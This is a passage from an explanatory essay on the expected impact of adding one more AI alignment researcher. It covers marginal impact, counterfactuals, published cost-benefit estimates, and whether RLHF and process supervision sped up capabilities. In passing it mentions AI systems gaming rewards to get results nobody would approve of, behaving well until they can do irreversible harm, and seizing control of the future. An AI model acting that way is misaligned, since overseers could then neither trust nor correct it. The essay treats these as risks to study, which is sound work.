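# Does One More Alignment Researcher Help? The Expected Impact of Adding People to AI Alignment

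## What does it mean to ask whether one more researcher helps?

AI alignment research is technical work meant to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend. A system that pursues other aims is misaligned, and many people in the field fear that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could permanently take control of the future from humanity. According to a career profile, *Building the field of AI safety*, the number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI, in technical and other roles, grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. Someone can think alignment is supremely important and still expect the next person who joins the field to make the long-run future worse.

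### The research and the risk

*AI safety technical research*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, places alignment research on a spectrum from experiments on current systems to mathematics about future ones. Interpretability researchers try to explain in human terms why an AI system does what it does. Other groups look for ways of training on human feedback that will still work as systems improve, or deliberately build deceptive models to study them. Theorists prove theorems about properties a safe system should have. People in the field disagree strongly about which of these approaches will work.

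Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, regardless of how they are used. In *Anonymous advice*, a collection on whether to take jobs that advance capabilities, 80,000 Hours notes that some safety work and capabilities work are intertwined, and that many of the ways to learn enough about AI to help with safety involve capabilities jobs. The two differ more clearly in their incentives. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Casper and Mindermann (2026) observe that companies and nations often compete on capabilities, while research on managing AI's risks is often in everyone's interest, at least where it does not touch sensitive intellectual property.

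An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Since no single researcher is likely to decide such an outcome, people who estimate a researcher's impact use expected value, which means they multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose a researcher has one chance in a million of preventing a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people. The expected benefit is 8,000 lives, although the researcher will almost certainly save nobody. If the same researcher also has two chances in a million of causing such a catastrophe, the expected result is a net loss of 8,000 lives. Counting future generations would make both figures vastly larger but would not change their signs.

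### The next person and the average person

The marginal researcher is the next person to join the field, and can have far less impact than the average member. *Expected impact of a career in AI safety under different opinions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, first estimated individual impact by dividing the chance that the whole field averts a disaster by the expected number of people in it. A commenter pointed out that this gives the average person's impact. A field of 500 people probably has much more than half the chance of success of a field of 1,000, so the second 500 people add less than the first 500.

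The commenter proposed assuming that each doubling of the field's total effort reduces risk by a fixed amount. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling from one person up to 1,024 cuts the risk by one percentage point. The ten doublings cut it by ten points, or about 0.0098 points per person. The 1,025th person adds log₂(1025/1024), or about 0.0014 points, a seventh of the average. The post's author accepted the objection and added a correction to the spreadsheet behind the estimate, based on the user's guess at what halving the field would do. Another commenter doubted that anyone can draw such a curve. One brilliant researcher might be unable to solve alignment alone while an organisation of such people could. In that case, later researchers would add more than earlier ones, at least over some range.

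Diminishing returns alone only push the benefit of adding a person towards zero, but the net effect can become negative if the harms do not diminish as well. Suppose each person in the example also raises the risk by 0.003 points through side effects, however large the field is. The average member then reduces risk by a net 0.0068 points, while the next recruit increases it by 0.0016. A good record for the field so far is therefore weaker evidence about the next recruit than it looks.

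### What would have happened anyway

A person's output also differs from their impact, which depends on what would have happened without them. In *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, 80,000 Hours gives the example of a bystander who pushes paramedics aside at an accident and performs CPR. The patient survives with permanent spinal damage. The bystander has saved a life but made the outcome worse, because the paramedics would have brought about a full recovery. Similarly, a new research project can do harm if it takes the place of a better one that somebody else was about to start.

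The difference someone makes by taking a job depends largely on who else would have filled it. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations has saved fewer than 100 additional lives if another surgeon would have taken the job. 80,000 Hours based its early advice on this argument but later gave it less weight. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) explains that skilled posts often go unfilled because no suitable substitute is available. If there is a runner-up, that person is also free to do something else.

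Suppose a new hire does work worth 100 units. There is a 60% chance that the runner-up would otherwise have taken the post and done work worth 80, and the runner-up would do work worth 30 in their next-best job. The hire's impact is 100 − 0.6 × 80 + 0.6 × 30, or 70 units. If the runner-up would certainly have filled the post, the impact falls to 50, and the hire adds a person to the field only if the runner-up finds another post in it.

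The effect of adding a researcher also depends on what they would have done instead. Recruiting someone from a capabilities team adds one person to alignment and removes one from capabilities. MATS (2023) says in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* that it thinks most of the people it trains for alignment research would have ended up working in AI or machine learning anyway. The Forum post considers a different alternative, "a regular career in academia or something". A job like that, with no particular effect on AI, is the most natural baseline for judging whether a researcher helps or harms.

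Choosing a different baseline changes the question. Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, argues that many recent hires at large safety organisations could do more good by founding, or joining early, organisations that bring people into the field. This claim is about the best use of talented people, so one can accept it and still think their current research is worth having.

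### Estimates made before anyone has chosen an agenda

An agenda-blind estimate is an estimate of a researcher's impact made without knowing which research programme they will join. It is a weighted average,

E = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

where p₁ is the probability that a newcomer joins the first programme, v₁ is the impact of one more person there, and so on through all the programmes. The weights should describe newcomers, who may not spread themselves across programmes as the existing field does.

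The average contribution can differ greatly from the typical one. The Forum post argues that newcomers who know nothing yet about their own ability should expect to contribute the mean, as a random draw from the field would, and that the median researcher contributes less than this. Suppose that of 100 newcomers, 70 join programmes that achieve nothing, 20 join programmes where each adds 5 units, 8 join programmes where each does 10 units of harm, and 2 join programmes where each adds 50. The total is 120 units and the average is +1.2, although most newcomers contribute nothing. Without the last two people, the average would be about +0.2. An agenda-blind estimate can therefore depend heavily on rare successes, which are hard to count in advance.

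Funders face the problem because they often pay for people long before those people have research plans. Bergal works at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, on a team that gave away over $150 million in 2025 to increase the number of talented people working against global catastrophes. The team funds conferences, training programmes and student groups, whose new members rarely have a research agenda to assess. In 2023 it surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and a quarter of them named a university group, unprompted, among the four main influences on their careers. Bergal cautions that the team gathered the respondents in an ad hoc way and that their answers may be skewed.

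A career adviser may be just as far from the eventual research. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, told Bergal that when he had a call with 80,000 Hours as an undergraduate, he was pretty sure he would go into finance. He later did three internships, including one in theory and one in experimental work, before finding at Anthropic that interpretability suited him. An estimate made at the time of the call could not have included his interpretability work. 80,000 Hours still recommends the career, but lists "a real risk of doing harm" among its drawbacks. It warns readers that whatever they choose, some people will think their work is useless, and that critics of a strategy sometimes believe it will increase existential risk.

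MATS knows more because its scholars work with particular mentors, but it deliberately supports varied agendas, and several scholars have switched mentors partway through. It roughly estimates that, in the trade it is making, one more median scholar working on safety is worth five to ten more median capabilities researchers. This is a judgement, which MATS defends by arguing that most capabilities researchers do work of little consequence and that safety has more easy gains left. The estimate compares medians, but a cohort's total effect depends on the mean.

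An estimate averaged across all research agendas is much less useful to a researcher who has already chosen a programme. Whether the average is positive or negative, it could include several excellent programmes and several that ought to close.

### Five effects and their sum

One additional researcher can change five things:

- what the field knows about alignment;
- how long it takes until someone builds dangerous AI;
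- how readily companies and governments deploy such AI;
- the state of the field, including its standards, its mentors and the people it attracts;
- the value of a future in which alignment succeeds.

Researchers aim for the first effect. The second is usually harmful, because alignment findings can speed up capabilities (a capabilities externality) and reduce the calendar time left, which Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks more researchers cannot easily replace. A commenter on the Forum post gives examples of several other effects. Safety researchers have reasons to speak well of their own field and of possible employers, so they may give decision-makers a false sense of security, which makes deployment easier. Competition for jobs and status may also lead researchers to publish insights they should keep private, which falls partly under time and partly under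 the state of the field. The fifth effect differs from the others because it concerns what people, or the AI systems they control, do with the future after alignment has worked.

The sum can be made a little more exact. Let P be the probability that alignment succeeds and W the value of the future if it does, and count failure as zero. The expected value of the future is P × W. For a change as small as one researcher,

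ΔV ≈ W × (k + t + d + f) + P × w

where k, t, d and f are the changes in P that come through knowledge, time, deployment and the field, and w is the change in W. Each consequence should go in once. If the researcher trains a student who later makes a discovery, the discovery counts under the field and not again under knowledge.

The table gives invented values for the five terms, in units of one ten-millionth of W. The loss of time is 50% larger in the second column of figures, and the gain in knowledge is 25% smaller in the third.

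| Effect | First guess | Larger loss of time | Smaller gain in knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | +10 | +10 | +7.5 |
| Time | −6 | −9 | −6 |
| Deployment | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| State of the field | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Value of success | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | +2 | −1 | −0.5 |

Either revision turns a good recruit into a bad one, and neither is large for this subject, where informed people disagree by far more than a quarter. If each of the five first guesses has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3, the total has a standard deviation of about 6.7, and the chance that the true total is positive is only about 62%. The sign of the total is fragile because it combines large terms with opposite signs. If the knowledge term were +10 and the other four summed to −1, the total would be +9, and it would stay positive even if the knowledge term were halved.

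### Useless, harmful, or impossible to judge

Critics of alignment research make at least three different claims, which are easily confused. Some say the work is useless, meaning that it adds almost nothing to what anyone needs to know. Some say it is harmful, meaning that its net effect is negative. Others say nobody can tell whether the net effect is positive or negative.

Calling research useless is mainly a claim about the knowledge term, and the other four terms can still matter. In the discussion under Bergal's essay, one commenter says most current alignment work is useless, like most work in any field, but thinks people who enter AI safety still do good, chiefly by helping others understand what is at stake. Useless research can also do harm. A project that teaches nobody anything about alignment but makes a product easier to sell is harmful if the sale brings dangerous AI closer.

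People who claim that one more researcher would do more harm than good need some estimate of both, just as the optimists do. Listing ways a researcher could do damage doesn't show that the damage would exceed the benefit.

The third claim is an instance of what philosophers call cluelessness, which means having no adequate grounds for judging whether an act's total consequences are good or bad. This goes beyond ordinary uncertainty. In the example above, the chance of doing harm was 38%, but somebody who trusted the probabilities would still add the researcher because the expected total was +2, whereas a clueless person has no probabilities to rely on. The Forum post's author grants that the long-term effects of nearly all actions have "tremendous sign uncertainty" but regards extinction as a relatively clear case. After a challenge from a commenter, the author added that unforeseen harms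 might outweigh the benefits, though they would have to be very bad given the stakes. However, one of the harms in dispute is a higher chance of extinction, in which case the stakes are equally high on both sides.

If we are clueless about whether adding a researcher does more good than harm, that counts against the critics as much as the optimists. Someone who believes we can't know this cannot also argue that researchers should stop because their work also advances AI capabilities.

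## Why do most estimates come out positive?

Most estimates of an alignment researcher's impact are large and positive. Some of the reasons are good: the field is small, the danger is enormous, and later researchers need earlier work to build on. But most of the published calculations also multiply together quantities that can only be positive, so the result cannot be negative.

### The case for one more researcher

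The argument from neglectedness starts with how small the field is. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, counts about 1,100 people working full time on AI safety, roughly 600 of them in technical roles. Capabilities research is far larger. Hazem cites, for another purpose, a survey of 2,778 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences, and they are only a sample.

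In a small field, many of the easier problems are still open and each person is a bigger share of the total effort. Suppose, for illustration, that 600 people work on alignment and 60,000 on capabilities. One recruit would enlarge the alignment field by one part in 600 or the capabilities field by one part in 60,000, a hundred times less. If the goal is for safety to keep pace with capabilities, the recruit would contribute more in alignment, even if they would be considerably better at capabilities work.

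The stakes are so high that even a one in 100 million chance, a hundredth of the earlier figure, would save more lives in expectation than most people could hope to save in any other career.

Early researchers can also make later ones more productive by working out what the problems are, building tools and training newcomers. If somebody writes software that saves each of 600 technical researchers 1% of their time, the field gains the equivalent of six people while they use it. This argument is weaker if powerful AI arrives soon. On Hazem's default assumptions, a student who graduates in May 2029 has about 3.6 working years before powerful AI arrives, which leaves little time for their early work to help later researchers. The same software might also save time for a team building products.

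Finally, people can switch projects. Suppose 60% of newcomers join projects worth 5 units each and 40% join projects that do 10 units of harm. The average impact is −1. If colleagues and funders persuade half of those on the harmful projects to move to the useful ones, the average rises to +2. This is a strong argument against halting the field's growth because of a few bad projects, but it only works if people can tell which projects are harmful.

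### Three calculations

Hazem found only one earlier attempt to calculate the value of a safety career, the 2022 Effective Altruism Forum post by Jordan Taylor whose use of averages a commenter corrected. Taylor starts with the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that does most economically useful work better than a very effective person in the relevant job, and puts it at about 10% within ten years, 20% within twenty and 50% within fifty. The next two inputs are the chance that such a system is misaligned by default and the chance that the alignment field averts the resulting disaster. Taylor sets the second at 10% in the scenarios where safety work plausibly matters, then divides by the expected number of people in the field and multiplies by the number of lives at stake.

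Suppose, for example, that the chance of AGI is 50%, and add two invented figures, a 20% chance of misalignment and a field of 1,000 people. Each person's share is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000, or a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting the disaster. If the disaster would kill eight billion people, each person saves 80,000 lives in expectation.

Taylor repeated the calculation under several sets of opinions, mostly with slow timelines, to see how much a person's views would have to change before the career stopped looking worthwhile. The work looked enormously valuable except to somebody confident that the field would be well staffed, that its research was very unlikely to help and that humanity would soon go extinct anyway. The weakest input is the 10%, a guess about whether an entire field will succeed. One commenter also pointed out that the result depends heavily on the very high value Taylor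 puts on the far future. The calculation has no term for harm, which Taylor discusses only in the text.

*Estimates of the Expected Utility Gain of AI Safety Research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is simpler and mostly counts years of life for people who are alive now or soon will be. Its low estimate assumes that 8.3 billion people each have 40 years left to live. Extinction in 30 years would cost each of them the last 10, or 83 billion years in total. The author assumes that twenty years of work by the whole field has a 1% chance of reducing the risk by 1%, which saves 8.3 million years in expectation. Divided among 10,000 researchers over twenty years, that is about 40 years of life for each year one researcher works, or roughly one life.

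The author's central estimate puts about 500 billion years of life at stake. It assumes that the field has 2,500 members, five years to work, and a 50% chance of reducing the risk by 5%. Each person's year of work would then save an expected one million years of life, or about one life for every five minutes worked. Assuming charity can save a life for £2,500, the author calculates that a safety researcher should earn £62.5 million a year.

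The two estimates differ by a factor of about 25,000, mainly because the author changed the guess about how much the field achieves. The calculation also treats risk incorrectly. It multiplies the years at stake by 5%, which is correct only if research lowers the chance of extinction by five percentage points, say from 10% to 5%. If research instead removes 5% of a 10% risk, the chance falls by only half a percentage point and the estimate is ten times too high.

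This calculation has no term for harm either. When a commenter suggested that much safety research might only make products easier to deploy, the author agreed that some people's work is probably net negative, "but everyone seems to disagree on whose work exactly". That disagreement makes it harder to believe that the field can steer newcomers away from harmful projects. The author also suggested that anyone who thinks only 200 researchers do worthwhile work should adjust the figures. But that adjustment counts everyone else's work as having no effect, when some of it may do harm.

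### A deliberately sceptical estimate

Hazem, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania choosing between AI safety and entrepreneurship, wanted a figure that sceptical friends would accept. Hazem expressed it as donations to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the cheapest ways to save lives, and used the language model Claude extensively to do the calculations and find sources.

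A new researcher is less productive than an established one, so Hazem counts the first two years at 0.3 of the field's average output and the next two at 0.7, figures derived from a study of Norwegian universities. At these rates, 3.6 years of work equals about 1.7 years of average work. Hazem includes future generations in the number of people at stake, but assumes a 2% chance in each generation that something other than AI ends humanity, and only a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe would be permanent. The right-hand column of the table multiplies the inputs in order.

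| Input | Default | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer's share of the field's total effort | 1.7 of 15,000 researcher-years | 0.00016 of a doubling |
| Risk removed by each doubling of effort | 5% of the risk | 8.2 millionths of the risk |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% | 6.1 in 100 million |
| Share of the work that nobody else would have done | 30% | 1.8 in 100 million |
| People at stake | 90 billion | about 1,660 lives |
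| Cost of saving a life through GiveWell's charities | $4,000 | about $6.6 million |

Hazem reports $13.6 million, about twice what these inputs produce, possibly because the spreadsheet includes a step that the post leaves out. Hazem then allows for the possibility that AI will soon end poverty or kill everyone, in which case saving a child's life today achieves less than it seems to. This reduces the value of a donation to about 74% of its face value, so matching the researcher's impact would take about $5.1 million a year in donations until AGI arrives.

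Six weeks after publication, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety pointed out a much larger error. Hazem had attributed a 0.75% chance of catastrophe to the group, but its 2022 estimate was 25%. Hazem could not say where the lower number had come from, and now endorses the post only as a demonstration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Using 25% multiplies the result by 33, to about $220 million. No correction to the risk could have made the career look harmful, because a probability cannot be negative.

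The weakest input is the 5% reduction in risk for each doubling of effort. Hazem took it from a comment under Taylor's post and says that nobody has measured it. The commenter had only supposed 5–10%, to show that a calculation based on doublings could give results not far below Taylor's. Hazem's final estimate is proportional to this number. Lowering it to 3% should reduce the annual figure from $5.1 million to about $3 million, or to about $1.5 million if the reader also uses the 0.38% extinction risk estimated by superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. Hazem gives $1 million, which matches neither result.

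The same ignorance can also be a reason for caution. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* argues that nobody knows how effective the work is, without claiming that it is bad. The essay recommends that people early in their careers consider hedging, for example by earning money to give away. That advice makes sense if the return might be close to zero, but it doesn't address the possibility that the return is negative.

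### What the next person adds

The LessWrong post divides the field's whole effect by its headcount, as Taylor's first version did, so it measures the average member and not the next person. To see how far apart the two can be, suppose that doubling a field of 1,000 would add 2 percentage points to the chance that alignment succeeds, and that progress rises with the logarithm of the field's size. The next person then adds

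2 × log₂(1001/1000) ≈ 0.003 points.

If the whole field adds 10 points, the average member adds 0.01, about three and a half times as much. (The two assumptions fit together if the logarithmic curve begins when the field has about 31 people, since five doublings take 31 to roughly 1,000.)

The answer also depends on the shape of the curve. Taylor's correction, which starts from a guess about halving the field, assumes that contributions shrink exponentially as people are added. In the example above, halving the field loses 2 of its 10 points. An exponential curve with the same total and the same loss gives the next person about 0.0018 points, while the logarithmic curve gives 0.0029. Even a good guess about halving the field doesn't show which curve is right.

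Hazem avoids the mistake of using the average because the calculation is based on doublings from the start. Correcting the mistake elsewhere makes less difference than one might expect. Dividing the LessWrong post's central estimate by three and a half to correct it lowers the estimate from one life every five minutes to one about every 17 minutes, which would lead few people to turn down the job.

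It matters much more when each person also does a fixed amount of harm. If side effects lower the chance of success by 0.002 points per person, new recruits help until the field has about 1,440 members and do net harm after that. With side effects of 0.003 points, the limit is about 960, so adding someone to a field of 1,000 does net harm even though the average member still does good.

The example also shows that neglectedness increases the size of a person's effect but doesn't determine whether that effect is good or bad. If doubling the field would be good, each person's benefit is larger in a smaller field and can outweigh larger side effects. But if doubling a field of 1,000 lowered the chance of success by 2 points, the next person would lower it by 0.003 points, and in a smaller field they would do more damage.

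### Are the harms really too small to matter?

Hazem tried to set a lower bound on the value of a safety career by choosing a pessimistic value for each input. This is reasonable if the researcher can only help, but it doesn't give a lower bound if they can also do harm, because lowering positive inputs moves their product towards zero and can't make it negative. Hazem also lists beliefs that would lead a person to reject the career, such as a very low risk of catastrophe or a field that achieves almost nothing, and thinks they would need to hold many of these at once. But a person could reject the career without holding any of them if they thought the research made catastrophe more likely.

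Michael Dickens, in a comment, called this the biggest thing missing from the model. He believes that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. He also worries, with less confidence, that work on today's models crowds out more important long-term research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that getting the sign right is the whole difficulty. He thinks it is hard even to be neutral, since worthless research still takes up attention and exaggerated results encourage false hope. Neither of them estimated how large these harms are, so although the calculation is incomplete without them, we can't conclude that the true answer is negative.

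Hazem replied, "I hadn't thought of this", and proposed a rough correction, which assumes a 90% chance that each doubling of the field reduces risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it increases risk by 10%. On average each doubling then reduces risk by 8%, so the career keeps four-fifths of its value. That result depends on choosing 90% and on assuming that the harm is no larger than the benefit. If the chance of harm were 50%, the expected value would be zero. Dickens answered that a newcomer should first be able to explain why safety work has done harm in the past and how they will avoid doing the same, and that this matters more than adjusting the inputs.

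A tool for comparing charitable projects, released in 2023 by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, already allowed for harm. Dickens helped to build it. The tool runs each project through thousands of simulated futures. In some of them the project prevents a catastrophe, in most it changes nothing, and in a few it causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened. According to Mo Putera, another commenter on Hazem's post, the default settings give a small AI alignment project a 96.4% chance of having no effect, and a 70% chance of doing good if it has one. At those odds, the project is bad on average only if the typical harm is more than 2.3 times as large as the typical benefit.

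With the tool's default settings, the average result is positive. In the results one reader listed, a small alignment project saved about 1,700 years of healthy life per $1,000, compared with 21 for a project that just meets GiveWell's standard. But Derek Shiller, who wrote the introduction to the tool, told the reader to put "very little trust" in the default settings because the team had struggled to agree on them. The positive result therefore depends on a placeholder, the 70% figure.

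When the model allows for a long future, the expected value swings between positive and negative from one set of 150,000 simulations to the next, and settles down only after billions of simulations. It swings because the decisive cases are so rare. The defaults assume that a small project lowers the risk of extinction by between 1 and 55 chances in a million. At the lower end, 150,000 simulations would contain an average of 0.15 in which the project saves humanity, even if it always worked as intended. The swings come from running too few simulations, and are not evidence that good and harm are evenly balanced. But because the decisive cases are so rare and we can observe only one history, we could learn very little from real experience about whether the expected value is positive or negative.

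A more serious problem, which Shiller raises, is that the tool treats its inputs as unrelated. If projects are more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity would have spread quickly through space, their expected value could be "massively negative". Suppose two futures are equally likely, one worth 1 unit and the other worth 1,000. A project has a 70% chance of saving the future and a 30% chance of destroying it. If those odds are the same in both futures, the expected value is about +200. Now suppose the project always succeeds in the less valuable future but has a 40% chance of success and a 60% chance of disaster in the more valuable one. Its overall odds are still 70 to 30, but its expected value is about −100. Shiller knows of no specific reason to expect such a pattern and thinks that, without one, the tool's results may be the best available.

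Most people who calculate a researcher's impact have assumed that the harms are too small to outweigh the benefits. Taylor's post originally asserted this without an estimate. Hazem had not considered the question, the LessWrong author conceded that harm occurs but left it out, and Rethink Priorities used placeholders for it. High stakes can't justify the assumption, because they are equally high for harm and benefit.

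A better argument for it rests on the same imbalance in numbers as the argument from neglectedness. Take the earlier illustration of 600 alignment researchers and 60,000 capabilities researchers, and suppose that speeding up both fields by the same proportion leaves the risk unchanged. An alignment researcher who advances capabilities a tenth as much as a typical capabilities researcher adds one part in 600 to alignment and one part in 600,000 to capabilities, so the harm is a thousandth of the benefit. The researcher would have to advance capabilities as much as 100 typical capabilities researchers to cancel out the benefit.

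Typical capabilities researchers may be the wrong comparison, so that bar may be lower than it sounds. A single technique that turns an unreliable model into a product millions of people will pay for could bring in more money and talent than a hundred ordinary researchers would contribute through their own work. If Dickens is right about the past, some safety research has already met the bar.

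## Does alignment research speed up AI capabilities?

Alignment research has sped up AI capabilities, and hardly anyone in the debate denies it. People disagree about how large the effect has been and how soon companies would have made the same advances without help from anyone worried about safety.

The most direct route runs through customers. A language model fresh from training on web text only predicts how a document continues, so it may answer a question with three more questions. Alignment researchers want a model that does what its user intends, and so does anyone thinking of paying for one. A technique that makes models follow instructions therefore brings in revenue, which attracts investment, which pays for larger models. (The scientist Michael Nielsen has built a wider argument on this commercial demand for safety.)

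Research can also show engineers how a model works. For example, someone who discovers why a model loses track of names in long documents learns about its reliability and also shows its developers what to fix.

Safety tests speed up capabilities less directly. Once developers accept a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a score) as a measure of safety, they compete on it. If models that know more also score higher, the easiest way to raise the score is to train a model that knows more, which is capabilities research even if developers present it as safety work.

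### From a backflip to ChatGPT

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without writing down what counts as one. People watched pairs of short clips of the robot and picked the better one, a model learned to predict their choices, and the robot learned to make movements that the model scored highly. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), lets people train a system towards goals that they can recognise but can't specify.

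Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, explains that he meant reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a first step. In his view, the simplest plausible way to align AI is for people to judge a system's actions by their likely consequences and train it on those judgements. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could do irreversible harm. But most researchers at the time thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took no interest in these deeper difficulties. He wanted to get the basic method working so that people would study how it fails.

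OpenAI then applied RLHF to language models and finished a first project in 2019. In 2022 it published InstructGPT. Its human raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT followed that November and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Analysts at the bank UBS could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster.

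In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and so deserved most of the credit for the product and for the race it set off between Google and Microsoft. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their makers by saying controversial things, and RLHF gave OpenAI finer control over that. Christiano thought ChatGPT had such an impact mostly because its chat interface was free and convenient, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He expected supervised training on examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect.

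Two earlier OpenAI models offer a partial test of what reinforcement learning adds. The company trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that human reviewers had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning against a model of human preferences. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement. Another commenter, who had run small Turing tests on the older model, found its dialogue unimpressive and ChatGPT's much better. However, OpenAI may also have changed the underlying training data between the two models. The older one already relied on human ratings, so the comparison can't show what a company would have sold without any human feedback.

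The critic later pointed to Sydney, the erratic chatbot that Microsoft launched in its Bing search engine in February 2023, as an example of a product without RLHF. That claim depends on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft trained Sydney. Another participant blamed poor training, because earlier models without RLHF had not repeated themselves as badly as Sydney.

### Would somebody else have done it?

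Christiano believes the team that built ChatGPT would have used RLHF, or something equally good, regardless of what he did. The critic replied that the team's leader, John Schulman, was also motivated by safety, and that no capabilities-focused lab had set up its own RLHF in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. (The gap was closer to two and a half years, which strengthens the critic's argument.) The one apparent exception was Anthropic, where many of the same people had gone to work.

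Another commenter argued that the work on RLHF made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that most science and engineering only makes things happen sooner, which can matter a great deal. He added that if the work did advance capabilities, that harm should be weighed against the benefits and doesn't show that the work was harmful overall.

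The critic had a better version of this objection. People working on RLHF had earlier defended it by saying that it might not happen without them, so they can't also dismiss the commercial harm by saying that it would have happened anyway. Christiano's position avoids this contradiction because his team worked on RLHF before it was worth much commercially. Researchers could therefore start on the next problem early, while companies gained little until the point when they would have developed RLHF themselves.

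That defence only works if researchers made good use of the head start, and Christiano concedes that they mostly didn't. He had hoped to build quickly on RLHF with methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides and a human judges. He expected these methods to give interesting results on fairly small models, but he underestimated the size needed by a factor of about 100. Most of the follow-up work did poorly even on GPT-3. He calls this the most compelling argument against the impact of the RLHF work, since the field could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that suited smaller models.

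He still sees other benefits. Few people outside the field will listen to warnings about how a method might fail until someone has built it, and such warnings are much easier to test on a real system. More ambitious proposals also need a model that can learn from expensive human judgements. Researchers who have taken one idea from theory to practice are better placed to do it again. He thinks each project needs its own argument that it addresses an important failure, and he doesn't claim that all work on RLHF counts as alignment research.

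### How many days did it cost?

The discussion produced numerical estimates, which are rare in this subject. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano first found this unreasonable, but was willing to accept it once he learned that the critic put total investment in AI at $200–500 billion, which made ChatGPT's contribution 2–5%. Overall, he guessed that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. The critic guessed 8–16 weeks, because the money ChatGPT drew in would go more directly towards general AI than most investment does, and because the race between Google and Microsoft might matter far more.

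These figures describe ChatGPT as a whole. The critic attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF, and half would be four to eight weeks. If others would have closed half of that gap within the period that mattered, two to four weeks would remain, though that second half is an invented figure. Nobody in the exchange measured any of these quantities.

Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and shortened the time to powerful AI by a few days. In the earlier illustration with 60,000 capabilities researchers, 0.3% of the total is the work of 180 people, well above the 100 needed to cancel out one alignment researcher's benefit. But the safety field was far smaller in 2017. In a field of 50, an average member does 2% of the work, almost seven times Christiano's proportional contribution to capabilities.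 On the illustration's assumptions, his work was clearly a net benefit if his estimate is right and RLHF advanced alignment at all.

Christiano also doubts that delay was worth much at that point. Without RLHF, he argues, people would have underestimated language models for longer, and spending would have risen more abruptly once they realized their mistake. He would rather see transformative AI arrive when training a model costs $10 billion than when it costs $1 billion. He expects most useful safety work to come when dangerous systems are close, so he thinks a slower start would have gained little. He compares withholding alignment techniques to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes will hurt more and voters will resist them.

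One commenter replied that it would be better if everyone noticed how capable the systems were and then chose not to rush. The estimates in weeks all leave out the effect that worried the critic most, which was the number of large companies that ChatGPT drew into the race. Regulators would find Google and Microsoft much harder to restrain than a few small labs. Christiano thinks the strongest case against people like him is that safety-minded people helped train language models at all. If he is right, arguments about RLHF in particular leave out most of the damage.

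### Rewarding the steps

A model can reach the right answer to a maths problem through bad reasoning. In process supervision, trainers reward each step of the reasoning, rather than only the final answer as in outcome supervision. This matters for alignment because a system rewarded only for results can learn to get them in ways nobody would approve of, and a person who checks each step might notice.

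For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI researchers collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps in solutions to maths problems and used them to train a model that scores solutions. When they picked the highest-scoring of many attempts at each problem, the answer was correct for 78% of a sample of competition problems, compared with about 72% when the scoring model was trained on final answers. The researchers presented step-by-step labelling as a safer method that also performed better.

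In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Supporters of process supervision, which rewards each step of a model's reasoning, described o1 as the strongest evidence yet that the method improves capability and safety together. They noted a fourfold improvement on a difficult test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). But OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied in its public documentation that it had used process supervision. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek built a strong reasoning model, R1, mainly by rewarding correct final answers, and reported that its attempts to reward individual steps had not worked well.

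R1 shows that companies could build reasoning models without process supervision. The alignment research may still have helped draw attention to step-by-step reasoning, but better performance at mathematics and programming was already an obvious commercial goal. The evidence that this research changed the course of capabilities is among the weakest for any alignment research said to have done so.

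### Does understanding help the builders first?

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, small components of language models that find an earlier use of the current word and copy what came after it. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and "Mrs" comes up again, an induction head makes "Dalloway" more likely to be the next word. This interpretability research was partly meant to make models easier to oversee.

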